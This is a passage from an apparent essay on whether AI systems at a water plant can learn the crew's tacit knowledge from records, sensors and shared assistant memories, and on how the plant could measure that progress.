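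The procedure also assumes that the tacit-knowledge score rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. A role that scored 0.67 would reach 0.70 after one year and fail the test it had just passed, perhaps after the plant had moved the crew. The lab's staff agreed on the weights among themselves and applied the procedure only to stylised examples, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The procedure's best feature is its timing, since it requires managers to ask what the crew knows before they commit to automation.

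### Will AI acquire the context by itself?

All of these designs might be temporary. The fact the AI was missing could have been on an electrician's invoice, and a plant can connect its AI to accounts, messages, sensors and recordings of meetings. An AI with access to the invoices could find two call-outs for the backup pump and flag them for explanation. It could go through twenty years of records before every plan, which no reviewer will do. If the backup pump started automatically once a week and ran under load, a pressure gauge might record the fault before anyone on the crew noticed it.

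The AI would not need to know everything to beat a human reviewer. In the earlier example, review caught 22% of missing-context errors. If 70% of the relevant facts leave a trace somewhere in the plant's records, and the AI finds and correctly interprets 80% of those traces, it will avoid 56% of the errors. Requiring the AI to know the plant perfectly would hold it to a higher standard than the operators, who forget things, leave for other jobs and believe things that aren't true.

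*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a prototype that might spread such knowledge. Each employee's AI assistant stores the decisions and reasons from that person's work, and the assistants can query one another. When Alice has trouble connecting a login system, her assistant finds the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier, so nobody has to interrupt him. Sundaresan has not yet measured whether this helps an organisation. He thinks such a memory captures only "residues" of tacit knowledge, and can capture only the relational kind, one of the three that Collins distinguishes.

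That limit seems about right for a memory built from conversations. With sensors and training on examples, AI could probably go further than Sundaresan allows, at least with bodily knowledge.

| What the crew knows | How an AI could acquire it | What it might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The backup has cut out since the storm | Invoices or automatic test runs | Faults that the test does not provoke |
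| The main pump sounds laboured | Vibration sensors | Sounds too rare for it to have learned |
| Which interruptions the town will tolerate | Complaints and council minutes | How people will react to the next one |
| Why the crew skips a step in the procedure | Recorded conversations | Reasons the crew would rather not record |

The problem in the last row may be the hardest to fix with better technology. People tell each other things that they would not say to a system their employer can search. Sundaresan hypothesizes that a central store discourages the contributions that would make it worth searching. He cites mixed evidence. Close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing in a study of military officers, but in another study, monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing. The crew will probably talk more freely near a microphone if nobody has ever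 used a recording to discipline them.

An AI can also have the relevant information and make poor use of it. Abaluck and colleagues reran their AI's feedback using the physicians' observations of each patient instead of the health workers'. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved. But overall, the AI still averaged about two suggestions per patient that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and more than one that would have moved it further away. This is weak evidence about today's AI, because the trial took place in early 2025 and models have improved greatly since. The physicians' notes were also probably incomplete, and physicians can be wrong.

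Another problem will remain however good the models become. Much of the written record exists because people were there to notice things. If the plant disbands the crew because the AI has read all their notes, nobody will write new ones. Sensors would keep running, but they measure only what somebody chose to measure, and a vibration sensor on a standby pump gives no useful readings while the pump is off. The plant would have to keep paying for test runs and inspections, by people or by robots, and would have to know which ones it needed.

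Organisations can measure whether AI is catching up. Anthropic points out that if expertise made less difference to users' success over time, this would suggest that its models had begun to supply the judgement users now bring. The water plant could ask its crew each month what they knew that the AI would have needed but could not have found. If the crew had nothing to list for a few years, including during storms, the plant would have good reason to trust the AI's picture of the pumps. It would also have little reason to keep a reviewer in the office, because the reviewer would by then know less about the plant than the AI.
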